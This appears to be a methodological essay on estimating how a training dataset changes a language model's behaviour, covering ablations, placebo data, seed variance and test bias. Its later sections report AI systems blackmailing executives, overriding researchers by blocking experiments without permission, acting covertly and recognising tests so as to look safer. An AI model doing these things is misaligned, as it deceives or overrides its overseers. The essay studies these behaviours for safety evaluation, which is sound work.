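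With a dataset, the main choice is between deleting it and replacing it. If the developer deletes the dataset and changes nothing else, training takes fewer steps (updates of the weights). The resulting model has not seen the dataset, but it has also had less training overall than the released model.

Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, separate these two differences. They measure a dataset's influence through the model's loss, a number that is higher when the model predicts a text less well:

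influence = loss on a test set without the dataset − loss on the same test set with it

In the conventional version of this measure, the model without the dataset trains once on the remaining examples, so it takes fewer steps than the full model. Isonuma and Titov instead train it for the same number of steps as the full model, drawing all the examples from the remaining datasets.

The choice affected Isonuma and Titov's results. They trained a small language model with 125 million weights on eight pretraining datasets of different sizes, containing 320,000 examples in total. Deleting the largest dataset shortens training by 30%, compared with 5% for one of the smallest. When they measured influence on a test set of toxic text, deletion made the large datasets look more influential because the models without them had trained on much less data. Keeping the number of steps fixed avoided this.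 Isonuma and Titov argue that fixed steps also suit the practical question better, since developers usually have a fixed amount of computing power and must decide which data to use it on.

Keeping the number of steps fixed also complicates the comparison, because the model sees more of the remaining data. If that data includes examples of frank feedback, extra practice on them may reduce sycophancy. In the running example, deletion might give the 16% we have assumed so far, while replacement with more of the remaining data might give 15% (also an invented figure). The dataset's effect would then be 4 points compared with deletion but only 3 compared with replacement. The developer could instead fill the gap with *placebo data*, material chosen because it should not affect the behaviour.

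The right alternative depends on what the developer would do without the dataset. If it would end training early, it should measure the effect of deletion. If it would use those training steps on other data, it should compare the dataset with that data. Placebo data is best for separating the effect of the dataset's content from the effect of the extra training.

### One released model or the average of many

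Because of the chance involved in training, the developer also has to decide whether the question concerns the released model or the models that its training would produce on average. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show why these are different targets. Suppose someone predicts how a model will behave after retraining on a given dataset. The average squared error of the prediction has two parts:

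average squared error = (prediction − average result)² + variance of the results around their average

A better method can reduce the first part. The second comes from chance, so no method that looks only at the data can remove it.

Ilyas and Engstrom propose fixing every source of randomness in training when the question is about a specific model. Training on the same data then always gives the same result, so any difference after removing some data comes from the removal. Wang, Song and colleagues use a similar definition for a single example. They keep the starting weights and the sequence of training batches the same, remove the example from the batch where the model saw it, and continue training.

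Wang, Song and colleagues define a dataset's contribution in a way that depends on when the model trains on it. In a model with 410 million weights, they found that data used near the start and end of training influenced the final model more than data used in the long middle stretch. Anthropic could therefore have changed the effect of its relationship data just by using it earlier or later.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to decide what should stay fixed. The model learns from answers it writes itself during this stage, so a model trained without the dataset will soon write different answers and learn from those instead. Training it on the released model's answers would hide part of the dataset's effect. It makes more sense to fix the scenarios and random seeds, let the answers change, and count the consequences as part of that effect.

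A dataset's effect on one model can be larger or smaller than its average effect over many retrainings. Suppose that removing the dataset while holding chance fixed raises the released model's rate from 12% to 16%, and that over many retrainings the rate averages 13% with the dataset and 18% without it (these averages are invented). The dataset then lowered the released model's rate by 4 percentage points, compared with 5 on average. The 4-point effect is relevant to a claim about Opus 4.7, while the 5-point average is a better guide to whether the dataset is worth using again with a similar recipe.

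Averaging the specific effects over enough random seeds gives the effect for the recipe, but not the effect on any one model. Shapley shares have the same limitation when they are calculated by repeated retraining, because this method gives the same scores for every model that a recipe produces (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024, *Data Shapley in One Training Run*).

An average can also miss a change in how much the models vary. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats a training dataset as determining a distribution of possible models. A dataset might leave the average sycophancy rate almost unchanged but make very sycophantic models much rarer. That would be valuable to a developer who can afford only one full training run, because the resulting model may not be close to the average.

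## How test choice and chance distort the measured change

After choosing an estimand, a developer still has to measure the behaviour rates that go into it, and those measurements can be wrong even when the right models exist. The choice of test cases, the grader, and similarity between the training data and the test can make an improvement look larger than it is. Chance can distort the result in either direction, because a developer usually trains only one model per version.

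### Conversations chosen because a model failed

A hard test often consists of cases that an earlier model got wrong, as Anthropic's stress test does. But failures are partly due to chance, because language models pick their words with some randomness. The same model may answer the same user sycophantically once and frankly the next time. A collection of failures therefore includes conversations in which the model failed by chance, and the same model will do better on those in a second test. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

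Suppose that an old model has a 5% chance of a sycophantic answer in 80% of conversations and a 45% chance in the other 20% (these numbers are invented). It fails in 13% of conversations overall, of which 4 points come from the easy conversations and 9 from the hard ones. If the developer keeps only the conversations that failed, about 31% of them are easy and 69% are hard. When an identical model answers them again, its failure rate is

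0.31 × 5% + 0.69 × 45% ≈ 33%

The developer chose these conversations because the old model failed in all of them the first time. If the new model were an exact copy of the old one, its failure rate would still be two-thirds lower than the rate in the recorded answers.

The simplest fix is to resample the old model by having it answer the selected conversations again. Both it and the copy would then score 33%.

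Resampling removes the effect of chance on individual answers, but the developer has still selected conversations in which the old model tends to fail. Suppose the new model is equally sycophantic overall and 20% of conversations are also hard for it, but only half of those were hard for the old model. The new model would fail in about 20% of the selected conversations, so the developer would measure an improvement of more than a third even though the two models are equally sycophantic.

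| Model (invented rates) | All conversations | Conversations in which the old model failed once |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, recorded answers | 13% | 100% |
| Old model, answering again | 13% | 33% |
| New model, equally sycophantic but with partly different weak spots | 13% | 20% |

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's weak spots are specific to that model. They tested small models of 1 billion weights with prompts designed to trick a model into answering harmful requests. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, they took three base models with different random seeds and gave each one the same safety training twice, which produced 150 models. They used half of each model's answers to find the tenth of the prompts on which it failed most often and the other half to score it on those prompts, which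 does the same job as resampling.

On those prompts, a second model built on the same base model failed 99.4% as often as the first. A model from another pretraining run on the same data failed 93.1% as often, and one trained on different data failed 91.9% as often. Resampling therefore removed nearly all of the spurious improvement when the two models shared a base, but left an improvement of about 7% when they did not.

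That is small compared with a halving. However, these were the most effective prompts in the collection, and most of the models probably failed on them often, so there was little room for a difference. The overlap looks weaker by another measure. When a prompt succeeded against one model at least nine times in ten, it did so against a model with the same base in 75.0% of cases, and against a model from another run on the same data in 60.9%.

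In its post on personal guidance, Anthropic says only that the stress-test conversations came from "prior generations of models". According to the chart's caption, the company graded each model on its new response, which suggests that Opus 4.6 also answered afresh. If so, the reported halving does not come from comparing new answers with recorded failures. The test still favoured Opus 4.7 if most of the conversations came from Opus 4.6, whereas conversations from older models or the Sonnet line would have put the two on more equal terms. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing conversations in which an unrelated model failed, or by choosing them without regard to failures.

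### How much the improvement depends on the test

Anthropic's results on suicide and self-harm show how widely a measured improvement can vary between tests of the same two models.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% | 1.4 points |
| Longer scenarios | 56% | 86% | 30 points |
| Stress test with real conversations | 36% | 91% | 55 points |

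Most of this variation probably reflects how hard the tests are, since a model that already responds appropriately to 97.2% of single messages has little room to improve. How the conversations were selected may also have increased the improvement in the last row, because they came from older Claude models. Either way, the improvement differs between tests, so a claim that a dataset accounts for half of it has to specify the test.

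Anthropic had earlier run a sycophancy stress test on real conversations without selecting for ones in which a model had failed. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of them, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Leaving out the filter avoids regression to the mean but makes the percentages harder to interpret, because some of the conversations may not have needed correcting. In simulated conversations, however, Opus 4.5 scored at least 70% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. Anthropic had deliberately reduced Opus 4.5's tendency to push back, which users could find excessive, and thinks this explains the poor result on real conversations.

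### A grader that shares the training's standard

Anthropic used Claude models as graders in both training and testing, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging sycophancy in the finished models. The instructions differed, but both sets favour frankness, and two Claude models may well judge frankness similarly. If the graders make the same mistakes, training will reinforce answers that only appear frank, and the test grader will score them as improvements.

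In an invented example, the test grader catches every sycophantic answer from the old model and correctly measures a rate of 24%. The new model has learned to begin by saying that it has heard only one side of the story, but it still takes the user's side in 18% of conversations. The grader misses a third of these sycophantic answers because of the opening remark, so the developer measures a rate of 12%. The measured fall is 12 percentage points, but the real fall is 6.

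Training the counterfactual model would not expose this error. Without the dataset, the model might never have picked up the opening remark. The comparison would then correctly show that the dataset lowered the score, but the developer would still be wrong about the behaviour.

Human reviewers need to check the grader on each model separately, because a grader can have a tolerable average error rate while being accurate on the old model and lenient on the new one. In its post, Anthropic does not break down the results of its manual checks by model.

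Chang and colleagues went further in checking their automatic judge, which often mistook refusals for harmful answers. The judge put the average failure rate at 52.8%, and an audit reduced this to 27.8%. Two of the researchers also labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them. This tested whether models with the same base really failed on more similar prompts than models with different bases, or whether the judge was repeating its errors on similar answers. Their labels confirmed the difference but made it somewhat smaller, with a gap in correlation of 0.156 against the judge's 0.203.

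A judge can be badly wrong about the level of a behaviour and still roughly right about the difference between models, but only if it makes similar errors on all of them. That assumption is risky when one model was trained against a similar grader.

### Training data that resembles the test

Researchers agree that a model should not train on the test questions themselves. Training on the same kind of question is legitimate, but it can distort comparisons too. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 base models on two popular tests, MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for mathematical reasoning. They compared models from before and after November 2023, because developers began to report around then that they were using test-like material in pretraining. To allow for differences in size, they fitted the equation

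accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + noise

Here C is the amount of pretraining computation, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of a random guess. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests and 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones. Afterwards, the newer models' lead was about half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero.

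Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the lead artificially. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data, and the copies outscored the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. The difference disappeared once both groups had trained on the data. Much of the advantage seems to have come from practice with the format. On two further tests, newer models had no lead when the researchers scored the probability a model assigned to each possible answer, but a large one when the same questions appeared as multiple choice.

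Anthropic's relationship data resembles its stress test by design, since both centre on conversations in which Claude tends to agree too readily. Better behaviour in such conversations is useful, but it may not extend far beyond them. A model trained on one-sided accounts of quarrels might still flatter someone's business plan. Anthropic found improvements in every guidance domain, though it measured all of them with the same kind of test.

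On a different test, Anthropic's automated audit tool Petri, Opus 4.7 had very similar sycophancy scores to earlier Claude models, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a press report reposted by a blog. Expert testers also found the model prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", which the relationship data should have reduced. These results would fit a narrow gain, but the evidence is weak. Petri's score from 1 to 10 combines how often a behaviour occurs and how severe it is, and Claude models already scored well, so a further improvement could be hard to see.

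The task data given to every model can be the target dataset itself. If Anthropic fine-tuned Opus 4.6 on the relationship data and then compared it with Opus 4.7, both models would have been trained on the dataset, so any remaining gap would come from the other changes. In the running example, this is the 2-point gap between 14% and 12%. The comparison takes one fine-tuning run on an existing model. Its main weakness is that Opus 4.6 would be trained on the data only at the very end of its training.

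### Models that recognise the test

A new model can also score higher because it has become better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews research from 2025 on training models not to take covert actions against their developers' wishes. In that research, reasoning about being evaluated made a model less likely to act covertly, so some of the measured benefit of the training may have come from the model recognising the tests. As reinforcement learning went on, models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, even when the training covered only capabilities.

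Developers can't rule this out by searching a model's reasoning for remarks about tests. The same review describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on safety tests but never mentioned being tested.

A more direct check uses a technique called steering. Researchers find a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes test-like prompts from ordinary ones, then suppress it while the model answers. If the improvement remains, test recognition can't explain all of it. Anthropic ran this kind of experiment on Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary, suppressing recognition made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Its rate of misaligned behaviour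 stayed below those of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had not steered.

Recognition therefore probably explains only part of Mythos Preview's improvement on those measures. The unexplained part may be larger than the comparison suggests, since suppressing recognition in the older models could have made them behave worse too. Results from one setting do not transfer reliably to another, so Anthropic would have to repeat the check on its stress test to learn anything about relationship advice. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which steering recognition changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions, depending on the model.

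A matched counterfactual model would remove the part of this problem that comes from differences in general capability, because both models would be about equally good at spotting tests. It would not help if the target dataset itself taught the model to recognise tests. For example, the dataset's synthetic scenarios may look slightly artificial, and the model could learn to be frank mainly in conversations that look artificial in the same way.

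### What the error bars cover

Anthropic puts a Wilson interval around each rate in its stress test. This is a range of plausible values for the rate that the model would show over an unlimited supply of similar conversations. If a model fails in a proportion p of n conversations, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For large n, the Wilson interval is nearly the same as the simpler p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). It is more reliable when n is small or p is close to zero.

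Suppose the developer in the running example has trained the counterfactual model and tests both models on 2,000 conversations each. The new model fails in 12% and the counterfactual model in 16%. The Wilson intervals are 10.6% to 13.5% and 14.5% to 17.7%, and the difference is 4 points, with a margin of about ±2, so the developer can be confident that these two models differ.

But the developer trained each model only once. With other random seeds, both might have come out at 14%. Counting 2,000 answers from one model as 2,000 independent pieces of evidence about its training is an error called *pseudoreplication*. A farmer who fertilises one field, leaves another alone and measures 2,000 plants in each has compared the two fields precisely but tested the fertiliser only once.

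The Wilson intervals are enough to show that Opus 4.7 is less sycophantic than Opus 4.6 on the stress test. To make a claim about the dataset's average effect over many training runs, the developer also needs to know how much the sycophancy rate varies between runs that differ only in their random seed.

Pseudoreplication can also occur within a test. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), a study of reward training, ran 8 task templates 20 times each for every model and used ratings of 40 of the outputs. The paper cautions that these are not 40 independent tasks and that its Wilson intervals ignore the clustering. If each template supplied five rated outputs, and outputs from the same template had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the 40 outputs would carry about as much information as 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 13, independent ones.

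### How much identically trained models differ

Chang and colleagues provide the most thorough measurement of how much a safety behaviour varies from run to run. A single model's failure rate typically differed from the average for its pretraining dataset by 3.44 percentage points. The averages for the 25 datasets had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so chance affected a model's failure rate about as much as the choice of dataset did. Comparing two datasets using one model each would have put them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. Averaging three models, each with its own base model, reduced the typical error to 1.99 points.

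Fine-tuning alone can produce a similar spread. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on five fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed. In the most extreme of several cases, the models' harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, so the typical spread was smaller.

Capability scores also vary with the random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the seed and found a training variance roughly twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually report. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 in accuracy across five seeds on one language task, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.

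It is uncertain whether a model as large as Opus varies this much. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds because fine-tuning large models is expensive, and its own experiments use three. Three runs give only a very rough estimate of the spread, with a 95% interval for the standard deviation that extends from about half to six times the measured value.

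Reusing the original seed does not solve the problem either. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their base models twice more with the same starting weights and data order, but small differences in the processors' arithmetic still made training diverge. After safety training, the repeated models' failures were only slightly more correlated across prompts (0.844) than those of models with different seeds (0.814). The correlation was 0.985 for models that shared the same base model. A developer who wants a close substitute for the counterfactual model should therefore start from a saved copy of the base model rather than try to recreate it from the seed.

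### How many runs a 4-point effect needs

Now suppose that the standard deviation between runs in the running example is 3 points (an invented value, though close to the one Chang and colleagues measured). With one model in each arm of the comparison, that is, one trained with the dataset and one without, the standard error of the difference is

√(1.2 + 3² + 3²) ≈ 4.4 points

The 1.2 is the variance from sampling 2,000 conversations per model, and each 3² is the variance from training one of the models. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about ±9 points, compared with ±2 when the developer counts only the sampling variance. On average, the dataset could have no effect or even make the behaviour worse. Testing ten times as many conversations would reduce the margin only from 8.6 points to 8.3.

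A fall from 40% to 20% would still clearly exceed a margin of this size. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a halving from a high rate, but it can easily hide the smaller contribution of a single dataset.

The developer can narrow the margin by training more models. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate requirement is

runs per arm = 7.84 × (2σ² + 1.2) / δ²

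where σ is the standard deviation between runs and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². With σ = 3 and δ = 4, this gives about nine runs with the dataset and nine without.

| Standard deviation between runs (invented) | Margin with one run per arm | Runs per arm to detect 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | ±3.5 points | 2 |
| 2 points | ±5.9 points | 5 |
| 3 points | ±8.6 points | 9 |
| 5 points | ±14.0 points | 25 |

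The developer actually needs slightly more runs than this, because they have to estimate σ from the same few runs. Detecting smaller effects takes many more runs. For an effect of 2 points with σ = 3, each arm would need about 38.

Developers are unlikely to pretrain a leading model eighteen times to evaluate one dataset. Chang and colleagues mention a project that pretrained ten models of 7 billion weights, using about 15,000 processor-hours for each, and those models are small by current standards. Repeating only post-training takes less compute and produces less random variation between runs. In Chang and colleagues' models, the pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in failure rates, the base model for 32%, and the seed of the safety training for 19%. If these shares apply to the 3.44-point figure, repeating only the safety training would give a standard deviation of about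 2 points. The shares are imprecise estimates, but they suggest that a developer who started every run from the same base model would need about five runs per arm instead of nine or more.

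## Training matched models with and without the dataset

In an *ablation*, developers train matched models with and without one component to measure that component's effect. This is the most direct way to find out what a target dataset did, because the model trained without the dataset stands in for the counterfactual model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic suspects a reinforcement learning environment (a set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers) of causing a fault, it compares models trained with and without that environment. The synthetic relationship scenarios are such an environment, so Anthropic could test them the same way.

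### Building the two arms

The developer first chooses a *branch point*, the saved checkpoint from which the two training runs separate. The best choice is usually the last checkpoint before the target dataset enters training. Both runs then share all the earlier training, so that training cannot explain a difference between them. Branching earlier takes more compute and adds random variation. If the developer branches too late, both runs will already have learned from part of the dataset, and the comparison will understate its effect.

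The branch point for Anthropic's relationship data is probably somewhere in post-training, while a dataset spread throughout pretraining has its branch point at the very start.

After the branch point, both runs should use the same code, settings and other data, in the same order. Deleting the dataset would move all later data earlier in training, and the timing of data affects its influence on the final model. It is better to leave every batch in place and swap only the target examples. In reinforcement learning, each model still writes its own answers.

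The developer must also choose which candidate model to keep in the same way in both arms, so if it picks the least sycophantic of several candidates in one arm, it must do so in the other. It should also check where the remaining data came from. If a model trained on the relationship data wrote some of the other training examples, the arm without the dataset could pick up the same behaviour from them.

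### Choosing what replaces the dataset

The placebo data that replaces the dataset should match it in length and format, so that both models train for equally long and get the same practice with, for example, long conversations. Otherwise that practice might explain the improvement. Anthropic could replace its relationship scenarios with conversations about planning a trip, again with two answers to each and a grader that prefers the more accurate one.

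A stricter placebo would keep the relationship scenarios but decide by coin toss which answer gets the better grade. The model would practise on the same topic without the grades pushing it consistently towards frankness. In the running example, the model trained with the dataset shows the behaviour in 12% of cases. The rates for the other models might look like this (the last two are new invented figures):

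| In the dataset's place | Behaviour rate | Gap to 12% | What could explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so training is shorter | 16% | 4 points | The extra training, the topic or the grades |
| Conversations about trips | 15% | 3 points | The topic or the grades |
| Relationship scenarios with random grades | 14% | 2 points | The grades |

Here the preference for frank answers produced only half of the dataset's 4-point effect. That would matter to a developer planning to write more data of the same kind, but not to one deciding whether to keep the dataset.

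A placebo can also have its own effect. Rewarding accuracy about trips might make a model franker in general, which would hide some of the relationship data's effect. The developer can check for this by testing whether two different placebos give similar results.

### Testing both arms fairly

Each arm needs several runs with different random seeds, about five in the running example if they share a base model.

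The test cases should be new to the models and to the people who built the dataset. Some should resemble the training scenarios, and others should be quite different, such as a user seeking praise for a business plan. A model that has learned only how to handle the training scenarios will improve on the first kind but not the second.

Graders should see answers from both arms in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, so their hopes for the dataset cannot influence the scores. Withholding this information from an automatic grader is easy, but people still need to check its mistakes in each arm separately.

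The developer should choose the main test and the number of runs in advance. Someone who keeps adding runs until the result looks convincing will sometimes find an effect where there is none.

### Adding doses and combinations

A *dose-response* design trains each arm on a different amount of the dataset, for example none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of it, and fills the remaining space with placebo data. Each smaller dose should be a random sample of the full dataset, so that the mix of content stays about the same.

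A steady trend across the doses is hard to explain by chance. If the dataset had no effect, five models would come out in the expected order only 1 time in 120. The trend also helps with planning, because if half the dataset works as well as all of it, the developer can stop paying for the rest.

A *two-by-two factorial* design tests two changes together by training four models, one with neither change, one with each change alone, and one with both. The earlier table of the old and new recipes, each with and without the dataset, has this form. It reveals the interaction, which is the difference between the dataset's effects in the two recipes:

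interaction = (12% − 16%) − (14% − 24%) = −4 + 10 = 6 points

An ordinary ablation of the new model would measure only the first bracket. But interactions are harder to measure than simple effects because chance affects all four rates. Detecting this interaction reliably would take about nine runs of each model if the standard deviation between runs were 3 points, as assumed earlier.

### A controlled pretraining study

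Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used matched models to ask whether the things a model reads about AI affect its behaviour. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. A second stage, called midtraining, added 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality material. There were four main arms:

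- ordinary training data
- the same data after a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with about 9% of the documents
- the ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly, equal to about 1% of the total
- the ordinary data plus the same amount of synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One of the actions was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers would want. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents based on 2,671 of these scenarios and held back the other 1,503. They also combined the filter with the documents about good behaviour, which completes a two-by-two design.

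| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by documents | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary, plus bad behaviour | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Ordinary, plus good behaviour | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Filtered, plus good behaviour | 4.2% | 4.0% |

The documents about good behaviour lowered the rate by about 35 points on the scenarios they covered and by almost as much on those they didn't. The model had therefore learned more than the answers to particular questions, although Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format.

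The arm with documents about bad behaviour is a useful substitute for a placebo. Both kinds of document deal with the same scenarios and add the same amount of training, so neither factor can explain the difference between 50.8% and 9.2%. The difference must come mainly from how the AI systems in the documents behave. But comparing the two kinds doesn't show how the effect of either differs from that of neutral documents.

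A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so high rates such as the 44.7% may reflect indifference more than a bad disposition. The low rates are easier to interpret because a model can't reach 9.2% by guessing.

In the factorial comparison, on the scenarios covered by documents, filtering reduced misaligned choices by 13.8 points with the ordinary data, but by only 5.0 points once the documents about good behaviour were present. As a share of the misaligned choices, those reductions were 31% and 54%. Filtering and adding the documents therefore partly duplicated each other when measured in points but reinforced each other when measured as a share. On the held-back scenarios, they overlapped by both measures. With only one model per combination, these results are hard to interpret.

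Tice and colleagues trained each model once, at a cost of about $35,000, because they couldn't afford to repeat the runs. Their error bars include variation across eight ways of presenting the questions but leave out random variation from training. The 35-point fall is still about ten times the typical deviation between models that Chang and colleagues measured, so chance is a less plausible explanation for it than for the 6-point rise in the arm with bad behaviour.

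The models were not perfectly matched either. The filtered model was trained on some of the remaining documents again to make up for the deleted ones, whereas the models with synthetic documents received extra tokens and had their data in a different order. Tice and colleagues took the baseline model from an earlier study and added their own midtraining. These differences probably matter little for the largest effect, but they could affect smaller ones.

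### How the branch point changes the result

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the synthetic documents later. One group of models branched from the baseline's pretraining checkpoint and received about 500 million tokens of the documents during midtraining. Another group received the same amount in a short extra stage after midtraining. All the models then went through the same post-training, which included ordinary safety data.

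| Synthetic documents | Misaligned choices before post-training | Misaligned choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good behaviour, in midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Good behaviour, at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Bad behaviour, in midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Bad behaviour, at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% |

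Before post-training, the documents had more effect the later they were added, even though the later arms used about a tenth as much material. After post-training, the model trained on good behaviour throughout did best. A developer who tested the models only before post-training would therefore have chosen the wrong time to add the documents.

Including documents about bad behaviour throughout pretraining made the model slightly worse at first, but after post-training it made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behaviour may make it easier for post-training to suppress, but they have no firm explanation. The result comes from a single run.

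An ablation that branches late takes much less compute, since midtraining accounts for only 9% of the tokens. But if the released model saw the dataset throughout pretraining, a late branch measures the effect of a different treatment. In either case, the developer should test the models after all the later training, because that is when users encounter them.

### Anthropic's experiments on blackmail

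Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on Claude models, which are far more capable than the models Tice and colleagues used. Kutasov's team wanted to correct a fault reported in Anthropic's earlier study *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested AI models as autonomous agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96% of runs.

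Tests of this kind are called *honeypots* because they bait a model with an unethical way to reach its goal. Kutasov and colleagues mostly report the average over three of them, which involve blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

Most of the experiments started from Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models. Anthropic had pretrained both before publishing the blackmail study, so their pretraining data could not have included discussion of the test. A newer base model might have learned from online discussion that the scenario was a test and that blackmail was the wrong answer. Both arms of an ablation would share this knowledge, so the comparison would still be fair in that respect. But if the knowledge had already brought the blackmail rate close to zero, the dataset would have had little room to lower it further.

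Later training matters as well as the age of the base model. Haiku 4.5's base model had not been trained on scenarios similar to the honeypots used in the test, but Anthropic trained the finished model on such scenarios.

### Good actions and good reasons

The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios like those in the test, collected its answers, and kept about 10,000 conversations in which it had resisted the temptation to misbehave. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on these conversations reduced its honeypot misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

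The researchers then gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the answers, for example to acknowledge uncertainty and to work openly within established rules. They deleted these instructions before training. In the new answers, Claude took the same kind of action but reasoned more about its ethical obligations. The best version of this dataset reduced misalignment to about 3%.

The comparison between 15% and 3% is more informative than either figure alone. Both datasets consisted of honeypot scenarios in which Claude did the right thing, and they differed mainly in the reasoning, so the first works almost like placebo data for the second. Kutasov and colleagues also repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 conversations per dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gap, though the length of the answers still might.

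Another dataset, called "difficult advice", was much less like the test. In it, the user faces the ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude never has to resist a temptation itself. 3 million tokens of this data produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of the honeypot data with ethical reasoning.

| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Honeypot misalignment |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
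| Honeypots, good actions only (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Honeypots with ethical reasoning (about 29 million tokens) | About 3% |
| Honeypots with ethical reasoning (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Difficult advice (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Difficult advice without the step that improves users' messages | 2% |
| Difficult advice without the step that rewrites Claude's answers | 19% |

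The last two rows come from ablations that each left out one step of the process that produced the data. In the full process, Claude wrote a scenario, improved the user's message, answered it with guidance from the constitution, and rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Not improving the user's message made no clear difference. Leaving out the final rewrite raised misalignment to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

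The study's clearest evidence about what made a dataset work comes from a model trained on similar advice conversations without the final rewrite. It improved by only 3 points, so practice with the format and topic probably contributed little. Kutasov and colleagues credit the rewriting step with a 19-fold reduction. That is the effect with all the other steps in place, and it might be smaller if the original answers were already very good. The researchers expect newer models could combine some of the steps.

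Kutasov and colleagues don't report repeating these training runs with different seeds. If fine-tuning runs vary by about 2 points, as the small models in Chang and colleagues' study suggest, a comparison with one run per arm has a margin of error of about ±6 points. The falls from 22% to 3% and from 19% to 1% are far larger than this margin. The first fall, from 22% to 15%, is only slightly larger, and the differences among 1%, 2% and 3% could easily be chance. The 3% is probably a little too low, because it comes from the best of several sets of instructions, and the best result in a group is usually partly luck.

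### Improving on the test but not elsewhere

The honeypot data improved Claude's behaviour mainly in situations like the test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, reports that this data did not improve results on a separate automated assessment, which looks for a wider range of misaligned behaviour. The model trained on difficult advice had the smallest dataset but did best in that assessment's overall category for misaligned behaviour.

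After training a model on scenarios like those in the test, the developer can no longer use the test score to judge how the model behaves elsewhere. A fair ablation on that test would correctly show a large effect, but the developer might still overestimate how much safer the model had become.

The relationship data also resembles its test, so an ablation would need to test for other forms of sycophancy, and ideally other forms of dishonesty, to show how far the benefit extends.

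Kutasov and colleagues find a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on synthetic honeypots, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. This fits the experiments, but it is much weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) shows that a perfect score on the blackmail test does not rule out other failures. In one simulation, a model working on an AI research project has objected to an experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, Opus 4.5 in 8 and Opus 4.7 in 2. The Claude models told the research team what they had done, which is less serious than secret sabotage, but they still overrode the people in charge. Lynch and colleagues deliberately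 searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, and caution that 20 runs per model are too few to rank the models.

### Training on documents and stories

In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues tried to change what Claude had learned about AI systems in pretraining. They suspected that Claude treated the honeypot as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in science fiction might. In one sabotage test, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

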